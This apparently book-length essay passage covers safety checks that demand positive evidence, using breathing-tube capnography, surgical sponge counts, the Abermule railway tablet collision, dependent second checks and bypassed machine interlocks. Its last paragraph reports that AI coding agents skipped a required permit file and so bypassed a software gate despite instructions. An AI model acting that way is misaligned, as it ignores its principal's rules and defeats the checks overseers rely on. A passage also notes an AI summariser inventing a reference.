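### Tests that can only answer yes

If seeing a result would make a supervisor feel safer, then not seeing it should make the supervisor feel less safe. Probability theory makes this exact:

P(safe) = P(safe | result) × P(result) + P(safe | no result) × P(no result)

The supervisor's confidence before the test must equal the average of the two possible levels of confidence after it, weighted by how likely each is. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence. It implies that a test that could never lower the supervisor's confidence cannot raise it either, an idea captured by the popular slogan that "yes" requires the possibility of "no".

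In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), AI alignment theorist Abram Demski argues that the slogan goes too far. Demski sometimes looks around and asks whether this is a dream, and always concludes that it is not. The test never returns the answer "you are dreaming", because Demski does not think to run it while asleep. It is still a good test, because Demski completes it only when awake. Demski therefore writes that "yes" only requires "the possibility of silence".

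A smoke alarm is silent when there is no fire, but also when its battery is flat. People carry on as normal in both cases, so the alarm is useful only if it can signal a fire. An evidence-requiring check instead holds the work until a test gives a positive result, indicating that it is safe to proceed. The test doesn't have to be able to prove that a hazard is present, as long as it rarely gives a positive result when one is. The drawback is that the check also stops safe work whenever the test fails to give a positive result.

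Demski acknowledges a weakness in the test. Demski has dreamed of waking up and vividly believed it, and people who are deceiving themselves cannot trust their own sense of having checked. Another of Demski's examples suggests a remedy. Someone who badly wants 8 + 8 to equal 12 will probably avoid doing the sum, but if they do it, their wish will have very little effect on the answer. So a designer should worry most about whether the person runs the test, and should ask for its output instead of their recollection of having run it.

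### Breathing tubes

Before many operations, an anaesthetist passes a tube through the patient's mouth into the windpipe so that a machine can take over breathing. The tube can instead enter the oesophagus, which lies just behind the windpipe and leads to the stomach. It then delivers no oxygen to the lungs, and the patient soon suffers brain damage or dies unless somebody notices. *Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation* (Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) cites an international study in which the tube entered the oesophagus in 1 of every 18 emergency intubations of critically ill patients. Staff nearly always notice. Chrimes and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that unnoticed misplacement causes severe harm in 1 in 10,000 intubations in emergency departments and 1 in a million for anaesthesia.

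Clinicians have traditionally checked that a breathing tube is in the windpipe by looking for mist in the tube and listening to the chest for breath sounds. Hansel, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical tests for confirming tracheal intubation or excluding oesophageal intubation*, pooled studies of how often such signs appear when the tube is in the wrong place. Their review also covers the oesophageal detector, a bulb or syringe that applies suction to the tube. The suction draws gas from the windpipe, which stays open, but not from the oesophagus, which collapses.

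| Reassuring sign | Misplaced tubes that show it | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Misplaced tubes among those that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist in the tube | 69% | 1.4 | 1 in 26 |
| Breath sounds over the lungs | 14% | 7 | 1 in 120 |
| Listening over both lungs and stomach | 18% | 6 | 1 in 95 |
| Oesophageal detector | 5% | 20 | 1 in 340 |

The calculations in the last two columns favour each test by assuming that every correctly placed tube shows the sign. The last column also assumes that 1 tube in 18 starts out misplaced. Mist barely changes the odds, although its figure comes from only 115 people and could plausibly be as low as 43%. Breath sounds do better, but relying on them would still leave 1 patient in 120 with a tube in the oesophagus.

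Chrimes and colleagues recommend that nobody use clinical examination to exclude a misplaced tube. In every case they reviewed in which someone listened to the lungs, that person reported hearing breath sounds. These cases overstate how often listening misleads, because if the listener had heard nothing, someone would probably have removed the tube and prevented the death. The same caution applies to their finding that the clinician who placed the tube never discovered the mistake by looking down the throat again, whereas someone else who looked often did.

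The guideline's main test depends on carbon dioxide, which people breathe out from their lungs and which the stomach does not produce in the same way. A monitor called a capnograph plots it as a wave. To accept the tube, the team must see "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide", which has four criteria:

1. The level rises as the patient breathes out and falls as the patient breathes in.
2. The height of the wave stays the same or grows over at least seven breaths.
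3. The peak is more than 1 kilopascal above the baseline.
4. The reading makes sense for this patient.

The last criterion relies on a clinician's judgement. Because a trace must meet all four criteria, the clinician can reject one that meets the other three but cannot accept one that fails any of them.

The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Sustained Exhaled CO2* explains that the college has retired the earlier British slogan, "no trace = wrong place", because it dealt with a flat line, while many of the fatal cases involved a weak or fading trace. The stomach can give off some carbon dioxide if, for example, the patient has had a fizzy drink or someone has pushed exhaled gas into it while ventilating through a mask. This carbon dioxide usually dies away over a few breaths, so the guideline calls for seven breaths.

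Joseph Parker, a previously healthy 18-year-old who had taken an overdose, died in Bristol in 2022, before the guideline came out. Two doctors placed his breathing tube using a video camera, and both said they had seen the guide for it enter the windpipe. The coroner's report, *Joseph Parker* (Voisin, 2024), records that they accepted that the tube was in place after seeing two or three breaths on the monitor. One said that chest movement, breath sounds and fogging had supported this. The tube was in the oesophagus, and Parker's heart stopped. The error came to light when a consultant arrived, saw no trace and checked where the tube was. An expert told the inquest that a misplaced tube can still produce some trace, that the standard at the time was to see a recognisable waveform, and that there had probably not been one. Voisin noted that no standard guidance then set out what the capnograph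 had to show.

#### What a missing trace means

Checking for sustained exhaled carbon dioxide is a test of the kind Demski describes. Detecting the gas rules out a tube in the oesophagus in all but rare cases, but its absence has many possible causes, including a disconnected sensor or a blocked tube. Suppose, using invented figures, that 98% of correctly placed tubes and 1 in 1,000 misplaced ones pass the test. If 1 tube in 18 is misplaced, about 1 in 17,000 patients who pass has a misplaced tube, compared with three in four of those who fail.

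In planned surgery, clinicians misplace the tube less often. If they did so 1 time in 200, four out of five missing traces would have some other cause. Chrimes and colleagues think this makes experienced anaesthetists vulnerable to error, since they have seen many missing traces and perhaps none caused by a misplaced tube. But a one-in-five chance that the patient is getting no oxygen is still intolerable. The guideline's default is therefore to take the tube out and give oxygen through a mask or another airway device, even if the clinician is confident that the tube is in the windpipe. This sometimes means removing a correctly placed tube, which usually does little harm.

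The guideline allows an exception if removing the tube would be dangerous. The clinician must tell the team why, and then confirm by another valid method, such as passing a thin camera down the tube, that it is not in the oesophagus. A plausible alternative explanation for the missing trace is not enough. Unless the trace returns, the tube must still come out eventually, because even a tube in the right place may be blocked.

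In August 2020, a plausible but wrong diagnosis delayed the discovery of a misplaced breathing tube in Glenda Logsdail, a 61-year-old who had gone into hospital in Milton Keynes with appendicitis. A consultant anaesthetist had put the tube in her oesophagus. When her oxygen level collapsed, the consultant diagnosed a severe allergic reaction and kept treating it, though the treatment did not help. The coroner, Cummings (2021), wrote in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that the consultant was mild-mannered and not dismissive, but conveyed "an infectious certainty" that kept colleagues from considering other causes. Eleven minutes passed between the cardiac arrest and the discovery of the misplaced tube. Logsdail died five days after the operation.

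According to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation*, the capnograph was running throughout, but Cummings found no evidence that anyone had looked at it to confirm the tube's position as Logsdail deteriorated. One anaesthetist mistook the air pressure wave for the carbon dioxide wave, and a junior doctor told the inquest that they had watched the wrong monitor, the Jersey Evening Post reported. Display layouts differed between rooms in the hospital. Chrimes and colleagues want manufacturers to make the carbon dioxide wave distinctive, for instance by shading it in, and they ask the anaesthetist and the assistant each to state aloud whether it is present.

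Some anaesthetists think the guideline relies too heavily on one signal. In *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement*, El-Boghdadly and Pandit argue for weighing several signs together and having two people see the tube in position. Their letter defending this view, *In Response* (2025), cites a patient who died after staff removed a correctly placed tube because the carbon dioxide monitor showed no trace. The published account has little detail, but it attributes the incident to a monitor that was not working. The guideline tells staff to test the monitor before the patient loses consciousness, and a team that skips this step may be reacting to a broken monitor.

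Combining signs helps most when they fail for different reasons. Mist, breath sounds and chest movement can all mislead for the same reason, because a machine pushing gas into the stomach can imitate breathing. In Parker's case they agreed and were all wrong. El-Boghdadly and Pandit's better point is that nobody has formally tested either approach. The guideline is a consensus of experts who collected their cases from coroners' reports and the news. There is also no sign yet that the problem is going away. The Royal College of Anaesthetists concedes that "we are not winning", and its national audit received six reports of unrecognised misplacement during anaesthesia, compared with four in an earlier audit.

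### Surgical sponges

Surgeons soak up blood with gauze sponges, which are then easy to lose inside the body. Under American nursing standards, staff count the sponges once at the start of an operation and twice at the end. If any are missing, the team searches by hand or takes an X-ray.

*Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery* (Gawande, Studdert and colleagues, 2003) used a malpractice insurer's files to find 54 patients who had objects left inside them after surgery, and compared them with 235 others who had the same kinds of operation. Among patients with a recorded count result, staff had recorded the count as correct for 30 of 34 with a retained object (88%) and 167 of 181 without one (92%). The likelihood ratio is 92 ÷ 88, or about 1.05, so a correct count, taken at face value, is barely more informative than the day of tests at Tyler.

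The insurer's 34 cases make counting look less reliable than it is, because a patient never appears in the files if a count reveals a missing sponge and the surgeon removes it. *Managing the prevention of retained surgical instruments* (2008), by Egorova, Moskowitz and colleagues, gives a fairer measure. As *Counts are good but not enough, study finds* reports, counts flagged 77.2% of the retained items and came out correct in 99.2% of operations without one. A correct count is therefore useful evidence that nothing was left inside, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 (99.2 ÷ 22.8), but it is not strong enough to satisfy an anaesthetist. Only 1.6% of mismatched counts involved a retained item, so staff responded to about 60 false alarms for each real one.

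The same study found that mismatched counts identified 77% of retained items but prevented only 54%. The gap may come from the X-ray that follows a mismatch. Steelman and colleagues cite a finding that X-rays during surgery detect 67% of retained items, and 67% of 77% is about 52%. If so, the mismatch stops the work as it should, but the X-ray is weak evidence for restarting it.

A sponge count is indirect evidence, because staff count the sponges outside the patient and infer from the total that none is inside. If they miscount at the start, or count one sponge twice at the end, the total can be correct even though a sponge is missing. In Gawande and colleagues' study, staff were also more likely to skip the count in an emergency, when a bleeding patient cannot wait. Yet emergencies carried a higher risk of leaving an object behind. Of the patients with a retained object, 33% had had emergency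 surgery, compared with 7% of the others.

#### What scanning changed

One kind of electronic tag that hospitals have tried puts a unique code on each sponge. Staff scan the sponges in and out, so nobody can count the same one twice. Greenberg, Toidze and Gawande (2008) randomly assigned 300 operations to bar-coded sponges or ordinary counting, and staff using bar codes found significantly more counting mistakes. The trial was too small to show whether this left fewer sponges in patients, because retained objects are rare. Steelman and colleagues cite a rate of 1 in 5,500 operations.

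The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota later introduced coded sponges in all 128 of its operating and procedure rooms on one day in 2009. Cima, Kollengode and Clark's *Using a data-matrix–coded sponge counting system across a surgical practice* (2011) reports no retained sponges over the following 18 months and no significant disruption to operating times. Because every room switched at once, there was no comparison group, but a fall to zero across a large hospital is encouraging.

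The other kind of tag responds to a radio signal. Staff pass a wand over the patient, or use a mat underneath, and an alarm sounds if a tagged sponge is inside. This method detects the hazard itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone having counted correctly, or at all. Steelman and colleagues describe a study of 2,148 emergency operations. Staff had skipped the count in 45.5% of them. The detector prevented 11 sponges from being left in patients, and none was left behind.

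In the 319 reports, staff had counted the sponges in 247 cases and recorded the count as correct in 199 of them. They used a detector in only nine cases, and it found the sponge in eight. In six of those eight, staff had recorded the count as correct. In the ninth case, the detector missed a piece of untagged gauze, which hospital policy did not allow for that use. In five more cases, the hospital had a detector available but nobody used it.

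Steelman and colleagues calculate that detectors, used correctly, could have prevented up to 310 of the 319 cases of retained sponges. The estimate assumes that every sponge of a suitable type has a tag, that somebody runs the scan before closing the patient, and that the team trusts the alarm over its own count. Better evidence cannot ensure the last two. A hospital would have to require the scan before closing, with an exception for when a patient's life depends on closing at once.

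### Railway tokens and the Abermule collision

Early railways relied on messages between stations to establish which of two trains travelling towards each other on a single track could use the line. In 1874 a misunderstanding over a telegraph message led to a head-on collision at Thorpe, near Norwich. The engineer Edward Tyer then designed a system in which a physical object, the electric train tablet, represented permission to use the line. The tablet is one of several kinds of token that railways have used.

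The line is divided into sections, and each section has its own set of metal tablets engraved with the names of the stations at either end. The stations keep these tablets in a pair of electrically linked instruments, one at each end of the section. To send a train from station A to station B:

1. The signaller at A asks B, using a bell code, whether the line is clear.
2. If it is, the signaller at B operates the instrument there, which allows A to take out one tablet.
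3. Removing that tablet locks both instruments, so neither station can take out another for that section.
4. The signaller at A gives the tablet to the driver, who reads the names on it and may then enter the section.
5. At B the driver hands the tablet over, and the signaller there puts it into the instrument. This unlocks both ends for the next train.

The driver's own certainty that the line is clear does not count in the check. Holding the tablet for a section is evidence that the line is clear, with a very high likelihood ratio, because the instruments will not release another tablet while a train holds one for that section. A driver without a tablet learns nothing from its absence about whether a train is coming, but still has to wait.

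On 26 January 1921, a stopping train from Montgomery was due to pass an express from Newtown at Abermule, in mid-Wales. The station had a passing place, with single track on both sides. Staff there had already agreed to let the express approach, so its crew held the tablet for the section between Newtown and Abermule, and the instruments for that section had locked.

When the stopping train arrived, its crew gave up the tablet for the section they had just left. A teenage trainee went to put it back in its instrument, but met the relief stationmaster on the way and handed it over. The stationmaster had been at lunch and did not know the express was coming. The stationmaster mistook the tablet for a new one that would let the train continue to Newtown, and gave it back to the engine crew. They accepted it without reading the names on it, and the train left. It collided with the express on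 the single line about a mile away, killing 17 people, including the stopping train's driver and fireman.

The instruments at Abermule worked correctly and would not have released a tablet for the Newtown section if anyone had tried to take one out. The driver carried a genuine tablet, but it was for the section the train had just left. The trainee, the stationmaster, the fireman and the driver could each have found this out by reading the two place names engraved on it. The crew had probably received the right tablet on every previous journey, so being handed one had come to seem like proof that the line was clear. But only the engraving showed which section a tablet covered, so a tablet accepted unread is little better than somebody's word.

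The instruments distinguished one tablet from another more reliably than the people did. Railways commonly cut the tablets for neighbouring sections to different shapes so that nobody can put one into the wrong instrument, but there is no such test when someone hands a tablet to a driver. A mix-up was easier at Abermule because the instruments stood in the station building, where several people used them, and not in the signal box under one signaller's control.

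Railways can close this gap by connecting the tablet instrument to the signal at the end of the platform, so that a signaller can clear the signal only after taking out a tablet for the section ahead. With that lock at Abermule, nobody could have cleared the signal for the stopping train while the express held the tablet for that section, whatever the stopping train's driver had been given.

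## A second person as the check

Hospitals, power stations and chemical plants often require a second person's signature before risky work goes ahead. If the second person goes back to the source and works out the answer independently, agreement between the two is evidence. If the second person only judges the first person's answer plausible, the second signature is another attestation that rests on the first person's belief. The tablet check at Abermule failed in this way, because the engine crew relied on the stationmaster's mistaken belief.

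In hospitals, a check is called primed when the second person is told what to expect. In Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a consultant who used to study hospital wards gives the example of a nurse asking a colleague, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" In an independent or blind check, the colleague reads the order and the label without being told what the first nurse expects them to show. The consultant also came across the "goldfish check", in which one nurse holds up a bag of clear fluid and another confirms from a distance that it is saline, although the nurses joked that from there anyone could tell only that it had no goldfish in it.

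A second check can be independent of the first for one kind of mistake and useless for another. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, illustrate this with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same order will probably repeat any slip. Adding from the bottom up is better, but they can still misread a handwritten 3 as an 8 both times. If they start again a day later without looking at the earlier work, their arithmetic is essentially independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way both days. An accountant who redoes every sum won't catch a false but believable record of expenses, because the accountant has no other source.

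### How much a dependent checker misses

Swain and Guttmann's handbook set out THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. THERP includes formulas for dependence, which is how much one person's error raises the chance that the next person errs too. In the table, N is the probability that a checker working alone would err. The second column gives the probability that the checker errs when the first person already has, at each of the handbook's five levels of dependence. The other columns assume that each person, working alone, errs once in 100 times.

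| Dependence | Chance that the checker errs too | With N = 0.01 | Chance that both err | Highest possible likelihood ratio of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 (1 in 1,700) | 17 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 (1 in 660) | 7 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 (1 in 200) | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 1 |

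In one reading of the formula for low dependence, the checker repeats the first person's error 1 time in 20 and errs at the usual rate N the other 19 times. At moderate dependence the checker repeats the error 1 time in 7, and at high dependence half the time.

The last column assumes that the checker signs everything correct. At high dependence, a signature is only slightly better evidence than mist in a breathing tube. At moderate dependence, it is about as good as breath sounds, which the intubation guideline rejects.

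The formulas also show why telling checkers to be more careful achieves so little. If a highly dependent checker became ten times as accurate when working alone, the chance of missing the first person's error would fall only from 50.5% to 50.05%. Almost all of the risk comes from the checker's dependence on the first person, so only reducing that dependence will lower the risk much.

Adding more checkers is also a poor remedy. The consultant from Human Reliability describes a site that added a check each time the existing ones failed, until it had seven, though the consultant admits that the number may be exaggerated. If each of the seven had high dependence on the one before, an error would get past all of them about once in 12,000 jobs by the handbook's formulas, which is barely better than a single independent checker. The real checks were probably worse, because everyone did them at the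 same time and the handbook's formulas include only the influence of the person immediately before.

### Where the formulas come from

Swain and Guttmann chose levels of dependence that would give "believable answers" for the error rates usual in nuclear plants, rather than fitting these formulas to records of people checking each other's work.

Swain and Guttmann rejected two earlier schemes. The first spaced the levels of dependence evenly on a logarithmic scale. If two people each erred 3 times in 1,000, it gave a chance of about 0.00004 that both would err under low dependence, which they thought unrealistically small. The second placed low dependence a quarter of the way from N to certain failure. With N at 0.01, both people would then err 25 times as often as two independent people, which seemed too large a jump. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from N to certain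 failure and called these "interim values".

The handbook's plausible results are therefore not evidence for its formulas, since its authors picked the formulas to give such results. They advised analysts to use real data wherever it existed, and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. They left out negative dependence, in which one person's error makes the next person's less likely, as when rivals hope to catch each other out. They considered it rare in nuclear plants, where people usually cooperate.

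The interim values lasted into the final edition of 1983, which kept the formulas, and *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) still described THERP as the typical way to handle dependence. Newer guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, is based instead on how the first failure changes the conditions in which the second person works. An analyst first decides whether the two failures are independent or completely dependent. If they are neither, the analyst estimates how much the changed conditions raise the chance of the second failure.

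The formulas are best used for comparing arrangements. The least believable figure in the table is the 1 in 10,000 chance that two independent people would both err, because it assumes that they share nothing that could mislead them both.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have the most data on second checks, because many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that a systematic review published in 2020 found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the review's 13 studies were of good quality. Of those, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and one measured only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

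The favourable study followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 56% lower for doses that two nurses had checked. The study did not randomly assign nurses to check alone or in pairs, so the doses checked by one nurse may have differed in other ways.

The study with no significant difference was a randomised simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, and people on both sides of the debate cite it. ECRI's *independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites it in favour of double-checking. All the pairs told to double-check noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those told to single-check. For a wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. These differences are large, but the trial was too small to measure them precisely, and the two groups handled different drugs. Two-thirds of the double-checking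 pairs still missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the first nurse had doubts and the second wrongly offered reassurance, so a second person can remove a doubt that might have stopped the error.

#### What nurses did when the policy said "independent"

In a larger study, observers followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared what the observers saw with the patients' charts. In its policy, the hospital told nurses to check independently, explained why, and included a flow chart.

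The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. The rates are high because the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from mistimed doses. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

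The study is therefore good evidence that a rule requiring independent checks can lead to almost none being done, and fair evidence that primed checks add little. It could not test independent checks because 36 doses were too few.

Second checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to request them. The policy did not require a second check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one for 416 of them. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, so some may have been acting on doubt, which earlier evidence suggests is more informative than confidence. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, and being less distracted may have helped them as much as the second check did.

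Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A 24-bed children's intensive care unit later replaced double-checks of high-risk drugs with single checks and compared the two periods, which together covered 37,968 doses over 40 months. Reported errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not change significantly, and the time per check fell from 9.7 minutes to 1.94. But the error comparison relies on staff reports, and staff report only a small share of errors. Single-checking also leaves one fewer person to notice a mistake and report it.

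#### Outside hospitals

Other industries have even less evidence. Watson and Sides, consultants who helped a British nuclear operator review its checks, observe in *Check Mate* (2018) that high-hazard industries rely on human checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. At the operator, two-person checks had become a superficial routine, and staff disagreed about what the terms for different checks meant. Some relied on the other person to spot any errors. The paper gives no counts, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

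A 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues found only nine quantitative studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology laboratories, and no evidence that two people detected more errors than one. In some of the experiments, pairs cross-checked automated systems less than people working alone did. Most of the participants were students, and the samples were small. These details come from an article by Human Reliability, which used an AI model to help summarise the research. An earlier version of the article included a reference that the model had invented, which Human Reliability has since removed.

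### What makes a second check more independent

The simplest improvement is to have the second person produce an answer before seeing the first person's. For a drug dose, the second nurse would calculate the dose from the prescription and the patient's weight, then compare. Any mismatch would stop the work until the nurses found the reason. As with pilots' callouts, it helps to ask for a value. Human Reliability recommends, for example, that a checker write down the pressure on a gauge, but this is little use if the first person's reading is on the line above.

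A rule that specifies only how many people must check settles none of this, which is why the EU requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric matches.

Using a different instrument for the second check guards against errors that care alone would not reveal. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three safety devices with the same test equipment. If errors on the three devices were unrelated, each with a chance of 1 in 100, all three would be wrong about once in a million times. But a single mistake in setting up the equipment, also with a chance of 1 in 100, would make all three wrong. Swain and Guttmann judged that 9 times in 10 the technician would get suspicious when the second device needed the same correction as the first. That leaves a chance of 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure for unrelated errors. Two people who share a faulty instrument can likewise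 both get a wrong reading, and neither may have reason to suspect it.

Separating the two people in time and place also helps, but it can delay the check until the harm is done. Watson and Sides distinguish checks meant to prevent an error from checks meant to reveal one. A colleague standing beside an operator can stop the operator from turning the wrong valve, but is likely to share the operator's view of the job. Someone who inspects the valve an hour later brings a fresher view, but this helps only if the plant can tolerate the error for that long. An injection cannot be undone, so the second nurse has to check the drug separately before the first one gives it.

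### What makes it less independent

Rank weakens a check because people hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. Watson and Sides found this at the nuclear operator, and Zhao and colleagues describe junior nurses who may not question a senior nurse's preparation. Choosing a close equal creates another problem because, according to Swain and Guttmann's guidelines, dependence between two people rises as they become more alike in status, training and responsibility. A better checker is probably someone with different training who is free to disagree, such as a pharmacist checking a nurse's calculation.

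Haste is harmful because it makes the primed check the easiest one to do. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague all kept nurses from double-checking properly. Some nurses also skipped the check when they felt confident in their own and their colleague's accuracy, which turns it into an overridable gate. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record who checked what improved compliance in some studies, but few studies tested these measures well. A barcode record can show that two nurses scanned the drug, but not that the second one thought about it. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks only in riskier situations and providing enough staff to do them. Independent checks take 6.4 minutes a dose, so nurses may not have time for them if a hospital requires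 them for most drugs.

Shared belief is the hardest to remove, because two people can work in separate rooms and still make the same mistake. If both nurses learned on the same ward to give a drug faster than the manufacturer advises, they will agree on the wrong rate however carefully they each calculate it. Some errors in the Sydney study may have been of this kind, since the reviewer counted departures from the manufacturer's instructions as well as slips. The second nurse can catch such an error only by comparing the rate with the written instructions, because asking a colleague would only confirm what they both believe.

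## How fixed checks get bypassed

When two nurses sign for a check that neither of them did, the hospital's records still show a working check. A bypassed interlock can also appear to work. Suppose a factory press keeps jamming, and the mechanic needs to watch it run to find out why, but an interlock stops it from running with its guard open. The mechanic bypasses the interlock and clears the jam. Nobody gets hurt, and doing the same next time takes less thought. Colleagues copy the method, and the supervisor, who needs the press running, doesn't ask how they fixed it so fast. Eventually someone leaves the bypass in place to avoid setting it up again. The guard is still on the press and the control panel still shows it as closed, so an inspector who looks only at those will find nothing wrong.

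A bypass left in place is worse than an override in one respect, because it removes the check for every later job and user, whereas an operator who overrides an alarm makes a judgement, however poor, about one case. WA FACE's *Safety Interlocks Bypassed on Feller Bunchers* (2019), a hazard brief from Washington State, concerns tree-felling machines whose hydraulics should work only when the cab door is shut. It describes bypassing this interlock as "a common practice", though it gives no count, and warns that a new operator or mechanic who doesn't know about the bypass could be hurt.

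### Guards on machines

The best-known figure on defeated interlocks is 37%. It comes from a survey of safety experts for the HVBG, then the federation of German industrial accident insurers. On average, the experts estimated that people in metalworking firms had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) describes the survey of about 1,000 experts and an examination of about 200 tampered machines. The experts, mainly inspectors and safety engineers, filled in a two-page questionnaire at the insurers' training centres, and the researchers received 940 replies (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*).

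The figure is therefore an average of informed impressions, not a count made in factories. Inspectors may also have formed their impressions disproportionately from firms that have had trouble. DGUV, the insurers' current umbrella body, still publishes a press release on the study that applies the 37% to machines, but the questionnaire asked about protective devices.

The second part of the study gives better evidence on why people bypass guards. Inspectors analysed 202 actual cases and asked the operators for their views. Operators often could not see the work well enough with the guard closed, or the guard slowed them down. Some machines could not do certain jobs unless someone defeated a protective device. When the larger survey asked experts which kinds of work made tampering necessary, they chose fault-finding 423 times and setting up 372 times, but ordinary automatic running only 143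 times. So people mostly defeated guards for jobs that the designers had not properly provided for.

Most of the tampered machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so old equipment was not the reason for the tampering. In some cases the supplier had explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools. Operators also rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did, and many faced no consequences from their employers.

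British research on computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal to a programmed shape, found similar attitudes. Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating the interlocks as the norm, especially while setting up a job, trying out a new program, or clearing away metal shavings. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, summarizes the research (report RR974) in *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* and cautions that the sample was small and may not represent the industry.

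Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* reports that experienced operators told the British researchers they knew the hazards and could work safely without guards by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. The operators thought warning signs were useful only for apprentices. Once operators can defeat an interlock, whether the guard is used depends on this kind of confidence.

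The newest German figures are lower. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024) reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had defeated protective devices on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%. Of the respondents, 63.3% named fault-finding, again the most common occasion.

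The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The newer survey covered many industries, and its figure for wood and metal firms alone was 29.6%. It also asked about machines rather than devices, and a machine with several protective devices counts as tampered with if someone has defeated any of them. The share of machines should therefore be higher than the share of devices, so tampering may have fallen more than these numbers suggest. However, DGUV recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, so the two groups of experts may differ. Most of the newer group thought tampering had declined over ten years, but 18.5% thought it had increased.

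About half of the respondents (50.8%) knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware of the tampering. Where supervisors had tolerated it at least once, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had been tampered with, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. These respondents were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by tampering (36.8% compared with 17.9%). Tolerance probably encourages tampering, but some of this link would appear anyway, because a safety officer who knows the shop floor well will hear about both the supervisors' tolerance and the accidents.

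### Bar codes in hospitals

Many hospitals check medicines with bar codes. The nurse scans the drug and then the patient's wristband, and the software warns if the two don't match the prescription. The check requires good evidence, since the wristband identifies the patient whatever the nurse believes.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They observed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed the software's records. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Wristbands got wet, torn or chewed. Scanners ran out of battery or lost their wireless connection. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, and the pharmacy sometimes sent a tablet in a different strength from the one ordered. Scanning could also mean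 waking a sleeping patient.

Nurses can record a dose without a confirming scan if they give a reason. In one month at four hospitals, they did this for 31,772 of 307,698 doses, or 10.3%. For 24,620 of these (77%), the only reason given was that the scan had failed, so the records don't show whether the bar code or scanner was faulty or the nurse gave up too soon.

The 10.3% also excludes the workarounds that matter most for the records. Staff sometimes scanned a copy of a patient's bar code that was not on the patient. The software then records a correct scan, even though the scan doesn't show who is in the bed. A hospital that judged its system by the override log would count these doses as correctly checked.

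A later study, *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, tracks scanning month by month across 613,868 doses on five wards of a London hospital group in the 16 months after the group introduced bar codes. It reports that nurses scanned between 5.6% and 67% of medicines, depending on the ward. Scanning fell from about 25% to about 5% on the busiest ward and also declined on three of the others. The pandemic, which arrived partway through, may explain some of the decline.

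The London software required a reason for every missed scan. On four of the five wards, the most common reason was an unreadable bar code, which was also the first option on the menu. Observers saw nurses skip past the prompts without trying to scan, so many of the "unreadable" bar codes may have been readable. The reasons people select may show only which option was quickest, which would make them a poor guide to repairing a check.

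The neglected check still helped the nurses who used it. In one month, on the four wards with enough scanning to analyse, the software gave 586 mismatch warnings, and nurses changed what they were doing after 216 of them. They did so after 82% of the warnings that they had scanned the wrong patient's wristband. Some of the other warnings were false alarms, for example when a nurse correctly used two 2.5 mg tablets to make up a 5 mg dose.

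### An optional guard in software

The live-music app's permit gate, described earlier, had also been bypassed before the night of the concert, in this case by AI coding agents. Meiklejohn had instructed them to include a permit file with every change, but they submitted changes without one. Meiklejohn first made the instructions more emphatic, which did not help.

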